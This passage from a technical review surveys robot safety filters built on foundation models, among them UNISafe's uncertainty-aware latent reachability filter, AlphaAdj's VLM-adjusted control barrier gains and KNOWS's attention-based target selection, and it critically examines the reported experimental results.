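*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's two stages to a small harbour vessel. After an alarm, a VLM chooses either one of up to 15 short routes drawn on the camera image or the option to hold position until a human operator takes over. The vessel also holds its position if the model times out or returns an invalid answer, cases for which AESOP has no rule.

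Newer models did not remove the delay. On 40 harbour scenes, GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds and scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the hazard. GPT-5 scored 0.87 at its highest reasoning setting, but took 59 seconds. Models often overlooked or misread the flag that warns of divers in the water.

Choosing a route was harder than describing the scene. The best system queried GPT-5 three times and took the majority choice, which human raters considered acceptable in 68% of scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the rightmost route in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the system's advantage over the rightmost-route rule could be due to chance.

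The group also ran five trials on the water, in which the VLM took about 30 seconds to answer. They triggered the alarms by hand, so these trials did not test detection. The method assumes that the vessel starts from rest, which avoids most of the problem that AESOP's planner solves. Holding position is a reasonable default in a calm harbour, but Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping can increase the danger.

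### Delays and anomalies in robot arms

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, also respond slowly. They often predict a sequence of actions that the robot carries out while the model computes the next sequence. In *DynamicVLA* (2026), each sequence had 20 actions and the model normally took about six control steps to respond. Success stayed stable with up to four steps of added delay and fell beyond that, because the robot ran out of actions and had to wait. The stored actions keep the robot moving while the model computes, but unlike AESOP's recovery plans, they don't have to end in a safe state.

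Detectors for robot arms also differ in what they can detect. *RC-NF* (2026) presents a real-time detector that takes the current task into account. Without the task information, its performance fell to about 0.6, because a movement that is normal in one task can be an error in another. AESOP includes the task in its scene description for a similar reason. But a description of visible objects reveals little about a weakening motor, and *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) warns that detectors based on foundation models may miss such mechanical faults. AWARE instead predicts the robot's next state and checks whether the robot moves as expected.

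## UNISafe: treating unreliable predictions as unsafe states

AESOP raises an alarm when the current scene is unlike those in its record. UNISafe, a safety filter tested mainly on robot arms, checks whether a learned model can reliably predict what the robot's next action will do. If the model can't, UNISafe treats the outcome as a failure, so the robot avoids unpredictable situations as it does dangerous ones. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) introduced UNISafe in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

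### World models and unfamiliar actions

In one of their tests, a robot plays Jenga and has to pull a wooden block out of a tower without toppling it. It would be very hard to write down the physics of the tower, or a function $h$ that is negative when it falls. A world model learns the physics from recordings instead. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a vector $z_t$, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action $a_t$:

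$$\hat{z}_{t+1} \sim f_z(z_t, a_t).$$

By repeating this step, a program can try out long sequences of actions without moving the robot.

The world model produces a prediction for any action, including one unlike anything in its training data, and the predicted state often resembles the states it was trained on. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car and a world model whose training data never included driving into a certain forbidden region. When the program steered the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it. A safety filter that relies on this hallucination will let the car drive in.

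### States from which failure is unavoidable

UNISafe extends the latent safety filters that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. These filters use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the robot has already failed, and computes a value for every state $s$:

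$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always takes the best available action. If the value is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a line it must not cross, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². The margin is 0.5 metres, but the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so the state's value is −0.5 and the filter should have intervened earlier.

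Nakamura and colleagues replaced the state with the latent state, the equations of motion with the world model, and the margin with a classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed. In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

They also tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those it spilled only one. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from stiffer M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the bags as similar, while the prediction network had learned only how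 Skittles bags move. The filter could not detect that its predictions no longer applied.

### Disagreement between several predictors

UNISafe adds an ensemble of small networks to the world model, five for the arm and ten for the simulated car. Each network takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The networks train on the same recordings but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where they had less training data.

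For $K$ networks with predictions $\hat{f}^1,\dots,\hat{f}^K$, the uncertainty score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

$$u_{t+1} = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat{f}^k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H_2(\hat{f}^k).$$

$H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of spread that has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. The score is the total spread of the predictions minus the average spread of the individual predictions. It therefore measures ignorance separately from noise, much like the mutual information that Lin and colleagues use for language models.

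With two networks that predict a single position with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the score reduces to

$$u = -\log\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between their means. If the means are 4 centimetres apart and $\sigma$ is 1 centimetre, the score is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. If $\sigma$ is 4 centimetres, the same difference gives only 0.12, because both networks already expect that much noise.

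The score depends on the action as well as the state because a wrong prediction can look familiar, like the position to which the simulated car seemed to jump. On a version of the car task, UNISafe detected 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter based only on the familiarity of the latent state.

### From a threshold to a constraint

Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ above which a prediction counts as unreliable. For a simulated block task, Seo and colleagues used 100 recordings held out from training. They took the 95th percentile of the scores within each recording, then set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. For a new recording of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will score below $\epsilon$.

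As with AESOP's detector, this guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. It can also allow many false alarms. For Jenga, the group used 30 recordings and set both rates at 90%. The cameras take 15 images a second, so a recording that meets the guarantee could still contain one or two false alarms every second.

The uncertainty then becomes part of the state, written $\tilde{z} = (z, u)$, and of the margin:

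$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The value function has the same form as before, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that helps the learning algorithm converge:

$$V(\tilde{z}_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\ell}(\tilde{z}_t) + \gamma \min\big\{\tilde{\ell}(\tilde{z}_t),\ \max_{a} V(\tilde{z}_{t+1})\big\}.$$

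Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, approximates $V$ from sequences that the world model generates. It also trains a fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ that picks the action with the highest value. Because $V$ accounts for future states, the robot also avoids states that would inevitably lead to an unpredictable one.

During operation, UNISafe predicts the state $\tilde{z}'$ that the proposed action $a_{\text{task}}$ would lead to, and chooses

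$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\tilde{z}') > \delta,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{if } V(\tilde{z}') \le \delta \text{ and the fallback's uncertainty is at most } \epsilon,\\ \text{halt} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The small margin $\delta$ allows for errors in $V$. In the implementation, the value network does not take $u$ as an input. The filter checks the proposed action's uncertainty separately and rejects the action if the uncertainty is too high or the value is too low. UNISafe replaces a rejected action entirely, unlike a CBF filter, which changes an action as little as possible. The last line of the rule assumes that stopping is safe, which is reasonable for an arm at a table but not for a drone in flight.

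### A push that only UNISafe rejects

Suppose a person controls the Jenga robot remotely and pushes the target block sideways instead of pulling it out. The training data contain 480 successful extractions and 90 failures, but hardly any pushes like this one. The world model predicts that the tower will stay standing, and the value of the predicted state is 0.6 (the scores in this example are invented). An ordinary latent filter with a threshold of 0.2 accepts the push, and the tower falls.

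UNISafe gives the same state and push to its five networks. Their predictions differ, giving an uncertainty of 0.9. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so UNISafe rejects the push despite the high value. The fallback policy then selects a movement that eases the gripper back. The uncertainty of that movement is 0.2, so the robot carries it out. If this uncertainty were also above 0.5, the robot would stop and wait for a person.

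### Failure rates with and without the uncertainty term

In the simulated block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran the task from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
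| UNISafe, noise and ignorance not separated | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but its rate was 20%, compared with 18% for the version that does not separate noise from ignorance. That difference is within chance variation. The clearer benefit of separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that the robot finishes the task more often.

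The results were less favourable when the filters supervised a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%, so success increased only from 52% to 57%. The ordinary latent filter raised the failure rate to 51%. A filter that overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions can select them as its fallback.

In the test on a real arm, the group replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the Jenga tower. With the ordinary filter, 41 of them (82%) failed, compared with 4 (8%) with UNISafe. The test did not measure whether the robot could still extract a block, and a robot that refused to move would have had no failures. In a separate demonstration, a person could still tilt and extract blocks with UNISafe active, but the group reports no success rate.

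The uncertainty term matters most when data are scarce. In the simulated car task, the training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random drives, the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 84%, and UNISafe's was 93%. With 500, both reached 97%.

### Pre-trained and task-specific parts

UNISafe contains no foundation model. Seo and colleagues call their world model pre-trained because they trained it before the filter, on recordings of the same task. They also trained the failure classifier, the ensemble, the value function and the fallback policy for each task.

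Nakamura's Skittles robot encoded images with DINOv2, a foundation model pre-trained on a large collection of photographs. Its prediction network, classifier and value function were learned from 1,300 recordings of the robot with the bag.

### When all the predictors make the same mistake

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a simulated car that drives through a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. If every network predicts that the car will move 10 centimetres and it moves 15, their disagreement is zero even though each prediction is off by 5 centimetres. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed low in the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

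The paper's own filter measures the error directly by comparing each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference, the update that CoSMO uses, turns recent errors into a radius $q$. The filter then takes the lowest value within that radius of the prediction:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius increased, and the filter steered the car away in time. But the filter can react only to errors that have already occurred, so the robot needs enough room to recover after the first unexpected one. UNISafe complements this because it can reject an unfamiliar action before the robot tries it, if the networks disagree. The paper's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it does not bound the collision rate.

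Noise can cause failures even when the networks agree and predict it correctly. UNISafe's value function is based on the expected outcome, so it can rate an action as safe if it usually works but occasionally topples the tower. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty margin and adds a learned disturbance that shifts the predicted distribution, so training also covers other plausible outcomes.

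### Refusing harmless actions

An unfamiliar state can be safe. In the simulated car task, the car could avoid the obstacle by driving off the edge of the mapped area, where the world model had no data. UNISafe would have treated this escape as a failure, so Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the area, using the car's true position from the simulator. On a real robot, such an exemption would require someone to know in advance which unfamiliar places are harmless.

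The Jenga robot tolerated a change in the colour of the target block, but it cannot reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different arrangement. The group expects it to detect such a tower as unfamiliar and stop. Stopping is cautious, but it limits the robot to one arrangement until someone records more data.

The latent state can also make a filter refuse safe actions. An encoder may discard a detail that matters for safety, such as an obstacle's exact position, so that a safe and an unsafe scene have nearly the same latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar pairs of latent state and action into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of 1,000 safe examples are in such cells. A filter that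 makes one decision per cell would then have to refuse at least 15% of the safe examples to reject every recorded unsafe one.

A trained classifier can still distinguish examples within a cell, so the overlap is not a strict limit for every filter. In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues found that a separate encoder trained only on safety labels produced the lowest overlap. The filter using that encoder also refused the fewest safe actions at the same permitted miss rate. Better uncertainty estimates would not have the same effect, because the ensemble receives the same latent state, which lacks the detail.

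### Errors in the value function

Exact reachability calculations become impractical with more than a few state variables, and latent states can have more than a thousand. Both groups therefore rely on a learned approximation of $V$. The simulated car is simple enough for a conventional program to compute the exact answer, so the approximation's error can be measured. Nakamura and colleagues chose 250 starting states from which the exact controller always avoids the obstacle. A learned controller with perfect knowledge of the car's position and motion failed from four of them, and one that used camera images failed from ten. The first controller didn't use a world model, so a world model cannot have caused its four failures.

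The errors were larger when training data near the obstacle were scarce. From 181 difficult but escapable starting states, UNISafe's fallback policy kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the ordinary latent filter. Neither group claims a formal guarantee for the whole filter. UNISafe's conformal guarantee covers only the uncertainty scores of familiar recordings, not the classifier, the value function or the fallback policy.

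*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on a learned model by building a CBF from measured obstacle positions. This CBF can guarantee collision avoidance but does not describe a spill.

### Constraints given in words

UNISafe learns one definition of failure and must be retrained to use another. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a latent filter that accepts a new constraint during operation, given as an image of the situation to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) describes one that accepts a sentence such as "avoid the milk box".

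Their filter uses the pre-trained vision-language part of π0.5, a VLA, to combine the camera images, the sentence and the arm's position into one vector. A value function and a fallback policy take this vector as input. Both are trained for each task on simulator runs instead of a world model's predictions, and the filter has no uncertainty term like UNISafe's.

During training, the simulator's exact distances determined what counted as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues had considered using a VLM to judge this, but the best of the eleven they tested recognised only 56% of failures in still images.

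In a simulated task where the arm moved a block to a goal, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of attempts, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better when the sentence named the next block to stack. With three blocks, the robot picked them up in the right order in 80% of attempts but completed the stack in only 52%.

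Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter followed the sentence or simply avoided everything. They placed two objects in each scene, named only one, and steered the arm towards each in turn.

| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
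| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

The filter clearly distinguished the two with familiar objects in the block-moving task, but with new objects, such as a moka pot, the difference shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. If these tests used 50 scenes, as the main ones did, chance could explain the remaining difference. Transfer to new block colours was better. With three blocks, the order was right in 82% of attempts, about the same as with familiar colours. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with new ones.

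The new constraints all used kinds of rule the filter had already learned, with a different object or colour. Tabbara and colleagues did not test new kinds of rule, such as keeping a cup upright. The filter does not measure its own uncertainty, so it would apply its value function to familiar and unfamiliar sentences in the same way.

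## AlphaAdj and attention-guided filtering: signals taken from inside the model

A robot can use a large model without waiting for it to write a full answer. While the model processes an image, it computes token probabilities and attention weights, which a program can read in a fraction of a second. AlphaAdj uses a VLM's token probabilities to adjust how fast a CBF lets the robot approach an obstacle. KNOWS, a filter for VLAs, uses attention weights to find the object a robot arm is reaching for and treats everything else as an obstacle.

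### From ten digits to a caution score

Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describe the current version of AlphaAdj, which first appeared in March 2026. A VLM with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, receives the camera image and a prompt that asks how strongly the robot should yield to what it sees. The scale runs from 0 for "no need to yield" to 1 for "yield strongly". The program fixes the beginning of the answer, so that the next token is the first decimal digit. If $M(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$, the caution score is

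$$s = \frac{1}{10}\,\frac{\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,M(d)}{\sum_{d=0}^{9} M(d)}.$$

If the model gives 70% probability to the digit 8 and 30% to 6, the score is their weighted average, 0.74. Averaging also smooths the signal, because a small shift in the probabilities changes the score only slightly, whereas a written answer could jump from 0.6 to 0.8.

An S-shaped logistic curve converts the score into the gain $\alpha$ in the CBF condition $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$. A higher score gives a lower gain.

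### Approach speed and the safe boundary

Suppose $h$ is the robot's distance from the boundary of the safe set, currently 1 metre. At that distance, a gain of 0.5 per second lets the robot approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and a gain of 2 per second at up to 2 m/s. The boundary is in the same place in both cases. If the robot always approaches as fast as the gain allows, after two seconds it is 37 centimetres from the boundary with the lower gain and 2 centimetres with the higher one.

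Moving the boundary, unlike lowering the gain, increases the minimum distance the robot must keep. If the designer adds 0.5 metres to the required distance and keeps the gain at 0.5, the robot may approach at no more than 0.25 m/s and must always stay outside the extra half metre. With only a lower gain, a robot that keeps driving straight at a person will eventually come as close as it would to a box. It usually leaves more room when it drives past, because it can't close the gap quickly enough.

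An advantage of changing only the gain is that the basic guarantee doesn't depend on the VLM. For any non-negative gain that varies over time,

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t \alpha(\tau)\,d\tau\Big),$$

so a positive margin stays positive however badly the model judges the scene. This assumes that the obstacle's position is exact, that it doesn't move unexpectedly, and that the robot carries out the filtered command immediately.

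AlphaAdj's own barrier uses squared distances, $h = \|p-c\|^2 - R^2$, where $p$ is the robot's position, $c$ the obstacle's centre and $R$ their combined radius plus any padding. With a combined radius of 1 metre and a gap of 1 metre, the speed limit is $0.75\alpha$ m/s, where $\alpha$ is the gain. AlphaAdj's gain ranges from 0.10 to 0.60, so the limit ranges from 0.075 to 0.45 m/s.

### The cap and late answers

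The VLM can lower the gain as far as 0.10, but it can't raise it above a cap of between 0.20 and 0.60 that depends on the robot's clearance and speed. In the March version, the cap starts from

$$\alpha_{\text{dist}} = \alpha_{\text{near}} + (\alpha_{\text{far}} - \alpha_{\text{near}})\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{m}{M_{\text{safe}}}\Big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the clearance to the nearest obstacle and $M_{\text{safe}}$ the clearance that counts as far away. The program divides the result by $1 + v/v_{\max}$ and never lets it fall below $\alpha_{\text{near}}$. With limits of 0.20 and 0.60, a stationary robot at half of $M_{\text{safe}}$ has a cap of 0.30. At full speed this would halve to 0.15, so the lower limit of 0.20 applies.

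The controller runs every 0.0167 seconds and sends a new image to the VLM every five steps. An answer takes 0.158 seconds on average, or more than nine control steps, and the controller uses the latest valid score in the meantime. AlphaAdj links each score to the obstacle with the smallest $h$ and keeps that score until the encounter ends. Otherwise, a robot that turned to avoid a person would lose sight of them and stop being cautious. But the score describes the whole image, so a person in the background can make the robot cautious about a box in front of it. A wrongly low score could also persist.

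If the latest answer is more than 1.8 seconds old, AlphaAdj ignores it and uses the cap alone, which gives the same gain as a score that means "no need to yield". So if the connection to the VLM fails while the robot is approaching a person, the robot becomes less cautious. The March version used a stricter cap near obstacles in this situation, but it could also raise the gain above the VLM's last value. Falling back to 0.10 would be safer, and would resemble the approach of Christensen and colleagues, whose harbour vessel holds its position when its VLM times out.

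### More clearance for a person than for an object

In the main test, Chen and Chandra kept the geometry fixed and changed only what the obstacle was. AlphaAdj left 0.405 metres more clearance for a human than for a benign object. Controllers that adapted to geometry alone treated both the same because they received identical input. In cluttered scenes where a person moved unexpectedly, all the geometric controllers collided and AlphaAdj did not. The system also ran on a Clearpath Jackal, a real wheeled robot.

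The March tests used a slower setup, with the VLM LLaVA-1.5 and an average delay of 0.695 seconds. They covered four obstacle arrangements in each of two simulated environments.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaAdj | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| AlphaAdj without the cap | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| Lowest gain throughout | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| Highest gain throughout | 2 of 8 | 6 |

The highest gain led to collisions in both warehouse arrangements where no obstacles moved, even though all of these gains are safe around stationary obstacles in theory. The robot probably couldn't follow the filter's commands exactly, because the filter chooses a velocity in any direction and a wheeled robot has to turn first. The cap therefore matters for basic safety as well as comfort. These early tests provide little evidence about the VLM's contribution, since the obstacles differed only in size, position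 and movement, and no comparison used the cap alone.

### A danger score and the chance that it is wrong

Chen and Chandra state that the score is not a calibrated probability of collision. It also doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. If the VLM can't tell whether a shape is a coat on a stand or a person, it might give the digits 1 and 9 a probability of 50% each, which produces a score of 0.5. If it is certain that the right digit is 5, the score is also 0.5, and the robot behaves the same way. The token probabilities distinguish the two cases, but averaging them into one score discards the difference. A planner that used a calibrated set of labels would prepare for the possibility that the shape is a person.

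*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) keeps the two quantities apart. It takes the probability of "yes" from a VLM under a positive prompt ($r$) and under a negative one ($c$). The danger score is $c$, and the confidence is

$$\kappa = \left|\frac{2r}{r+c} - 1\right|.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the danger is low and the confidence is 0.8. When both are 0.5, the confidence is zero, and a controller could slow down for that reason alone.

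Neither system can detect a confident mislabel. If the VLM mistakes a person under a blanket for a sofa, $r$ might be 0.95 and $c$ 0.05, which gives a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong answer. In AlphaAdj, nearly all the probability would fall on a low digit and the gain would rise to near the cap. The filter would still keep the robot out of the space the person occupies if the geometric map is right, but the robot would lose the extra clearance that protects a person who suddenly gets up.

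A danger score can also appear to work without responding to danger. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) tested a VLM's safety score in a driving simulator against two controls, a constant score and scores replayed from a different episode. The catastrophe rate was 28.1% with no VLM, 19.2% with the VLM's score, 17.6% with the constant, and 21.0% with the replayed scores. The benefit can therefore come from a general change in behaviour unrelated to the current image. *Seeing Before Colliding* calls its danger score calibrated partly because it stayed near 0.62 throughout training, but a constant would have been just as stable.

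A constant score can't explain AlphaAdj's 0.405 metres, because only the obstacle's identity changed. AlphaAdj's success in cluttered scenes could come partly from a lower gain overall. Replaying scores from other episodes would show how much of that success the lower gain explains.

Calibration can set an error rate for the danger judgement itself. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses conformal prediction with separate thresholds for the labels "safe" and "unsafe". In a driving simulator, the prediction sets included "unsafe" for 89.6% and 88.4% of the unsafe trajectories, close to the required rate. This method limits missed dangers, whereas the thresholds in AESOP and UNISafe limit false alarms. However, it requires collecting examples of trajectories that end in collisions.

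### KNOWS: finding the target from attention

A robot arm moving a bowl must touch the bowl and should touch nothing else. A filter that treated every object as an obstacle would prevent the grasp. Earlier filters use a VLM to identify the obstacle at the start, but this is too slow to repeat at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) instead takes this information from the VLA that controls the arm.

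A VLA has many attention heads. Each computes weights that determine how much one part of the input contributes to another, including how much each patch of the camera image contributes to the next action. Park's group recorded every head of the VLA π0.5 in four simulated episodes. They chose head 3 in layer 12, whose attention fell most strongly on the object to be grasped and later on the place where it belonged.

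At every control step, KNOWS does the following:

1. A segmentation model finds each movable object. The filter fits an ellipsoid around each one at the start and afterwards updates only its position.
2. The program adds up the chosen head's attention on each object over recent frames and divides it by the object's area in the image.
3. If one object leads by a clear enough gap, it counts as the target. If not, KNOWS exempts nothing.
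4. Every other object becomes a CBF constraint on the gripper.

Dividing attention by area keeps large objects from being chosen as the target because of size alone. If a bowl receives 0.3 units of attention over 600 pixels and a box receives 0.4 over 2,000 (invented figures), the bowl is the target because it receives two and a half times as much attention per pixel.

For a unit direction $n$, the barrier is the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and the obstacle's:

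$$h = n\cdot(p_{\text{grip}} - p_{\text{obs}}) - w_{\text{grip}}(n) - w_{\text{obs}}(n).$$

Here $p_{\text{grip}}$ and $p_{\text{obs}}$ are the two centres, and each $w(n)$ is how far the corresponding ellipsoid extends from its centre along $n$. The filter requires $h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)h_t$, so with $\gamma = 0.2$ a gap of 10 centimetres can shrink to no less than 8 centimetres in one step.

Park and colleagues call this a practical margin, not a formal certificate. If the ellipsoids are exact, a positive $h$ proves that they are apart. But the ellipsoids come from noisy camera data, and the filter uses a linear approximation of $h$. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still knock something over.

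KNOWS uses attention only to choose the target and takes the geometry from depth images. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark of navigation policies, suggests that a VLA's action scores would be a poor substitute for that geometry. Signals from the policies' outputs predicted collisions with AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.67, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for depth geometry on one of the benchmark's datasets.

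### Collisions with fixed and moving obstacles

The tests used four groups of simulated tasks. The table shows averages over the four groups, calculated from the published results. The "fixed" filter received the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updated it.

| Obstacle | Filter | Collided | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | None | 87.6% | 11.5% |
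| Still, near the target | Fixed | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| Still, near the target | KNOWS | 23.6% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the arm's path | None | 77.0% | 20.0% |
| Still, in the arm's path | Fixed | 23.9% | 55.6% |
| Still, in the arm's path | KNOWS | 31.3% | 53.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Fixed | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 26.9% | 55.8% |

The reported 43% reduction for moving obstacles is in percentage points. It reflects both attention and tracking, and tracking probably accounts for much of it, because the fixed filter kept using the obstacle's initial position after the obstacle had moved. With still obstacles, KNOWS collided somewhat more often than the fixed filter, which was given perfect initial information. Testing a filter that tracked obstacles but took its target from the instruction would show what attention adds.

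Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, and matching it to objects takes another 9.4. The whole filter takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps a second, which leaves almost no time for a slower detector.

### When attention selects the wrong object

If attention is spread over several objects, KNOWS treats them all as obstacles. The arm may then fail to grasp anything, but it shouldn't hit anything either. Attention concentrated on the wrong object is more serious, because the filter removes the constraint for that object. It keeps the constraints for the others, including the true target, which the arm now can't reach.

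The attention also comes from the policy that the filter is supposed to check, so it shows where the policy is heading but not whether it should go there. If the VLA misunderstands an instruction and reaches for a wine glass, its attention will probably be on the glass. KNOWS will then exempt the object that the gripper is about to hit.

Unlike KNOWS, the filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) applies a constraint to only one object, the hazard that a VLM names at the start. In six of 624 simulated episodes, the VLM gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter constrained motion around another object and left the real hazard unconstrained. The average collision rate did not reveal this error. KNOWS would have kept a constraint on the real hazard unless attention had selected it as the target.

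Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter does cover more of the arm. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions with stationary hazards from 31.3% to 25.2%. But if no action satisfies all its constraints, the filter executes the VLA's original action, whereas KNOWS stops. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in three of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

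### Semantic risk in the distance field

Unlike AlphaAdj, *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves the boundary. The robot builds a three-dimensional map from a single colour camera, and a segmentation network labels each surface. Before the program computes distances, it enlarges each obstacle by a margin that depends on its class. In the simulations, the margins were 15, 5 and 0 centimetres for high, medium and low risk. The program then stores the distance from every point to the nearest enlarged obstacle, and the CBF uses that distance as $h$. The gain can also depend on the class of the nearest object.

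A person steered a small wheeled robot towards a basketball and a dog, 12 times each. On average, the filter first intervened 0.36 metres from the ball and 0.56 metres from the dog, and the robot's closest approach was 0.14 metres from the ball and 0.41 metres from the dog. The test doesn't separate the effect of the larger margin from that of the gain.

Class-dependent margins helped modestly in simulation. Over 486 trajectories, they lowered the collision rate from 21.8% to 20.0%, or about nine fewer collisions, while average progress to the goal fell from 70% to 60%. For high-risk objects, the collision rate fell from 14.6% to 11.6%. The simulation assigned risk by object size, so it tested the mechanism but not whether the labels captured danger. One trajectory in five still ended in a collision even though the filter enforced a CBF, which shows how much the filter depends on the map.

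If the network labels the dog as a ball, the robot loses the extra margin but still avoids the dog's mapped outline. Unlike a wrong score in AlphaAdj, a wrong label can also remove an obstacle from the distance field, because the program can delete surfaces whose labels are not on its list of obstacles. If the network takes the dog for part of a rug and "rug" isn't on the list, the dog disappears and nothing keeps the robot from hitting it.

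The method reduces single-frame errors by voting. Each stored label has a weight that grows when a new frame matches it and shrinks when it doesn't, and the label changes only when the weight falls below zero. A correction can create a new problem. If the label changes from "ball" to "dog", the boundary moves outwards, and a robot 10 centimetres from the dog would suddenly be inside a 15-centimetre margin. Zhang and colleagues leave uncertainty in perception to future work.

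*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) builds its risk field from pairs of objects, such as a cup and a laptop. A VLM proposes the dangerous pairs, and any pair it doesn't propose adds nothing to the field. In a small test on a real arm, the violation rate fell from 80% to zero in both tasks, although the arm completed one of them only 80% of the time.

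In *SemSafe-3DGS*, Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026) try to capture both danger and uncertainty in one number. They multiply the clearance to each part of the map by a positive weight, which is smaller for objects that are dangerous or have uncertain labels. Because the weight is positive, a clearance of zero stays zero, so even a wrong weight cannot permit a collision with a mapped obstacle. If the map has only one part and the gain is constant, the weight cancels from both sides of the CBF condition and has no effect.

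The weight matters once the filter combines many parts into one barrier through a smooth approximation of the minimum. With $N$ parts at the same distance, weight $\kappa$ and smoothing constant $\beta$, the combined barrier reaches zero at a clearance of $\log N/(\beta\kappa)$. Halving the weight doubles this clearance. But the clearance also depends on how many parts the mapping program used for the object, a number unrelated to how dangerous the object is. In the experiments, the weights depended only on class labels from the dataset's annotations, so the tests did not include uncertain labels.

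## Tests of whether models handle uncertainty without an explicit constraint

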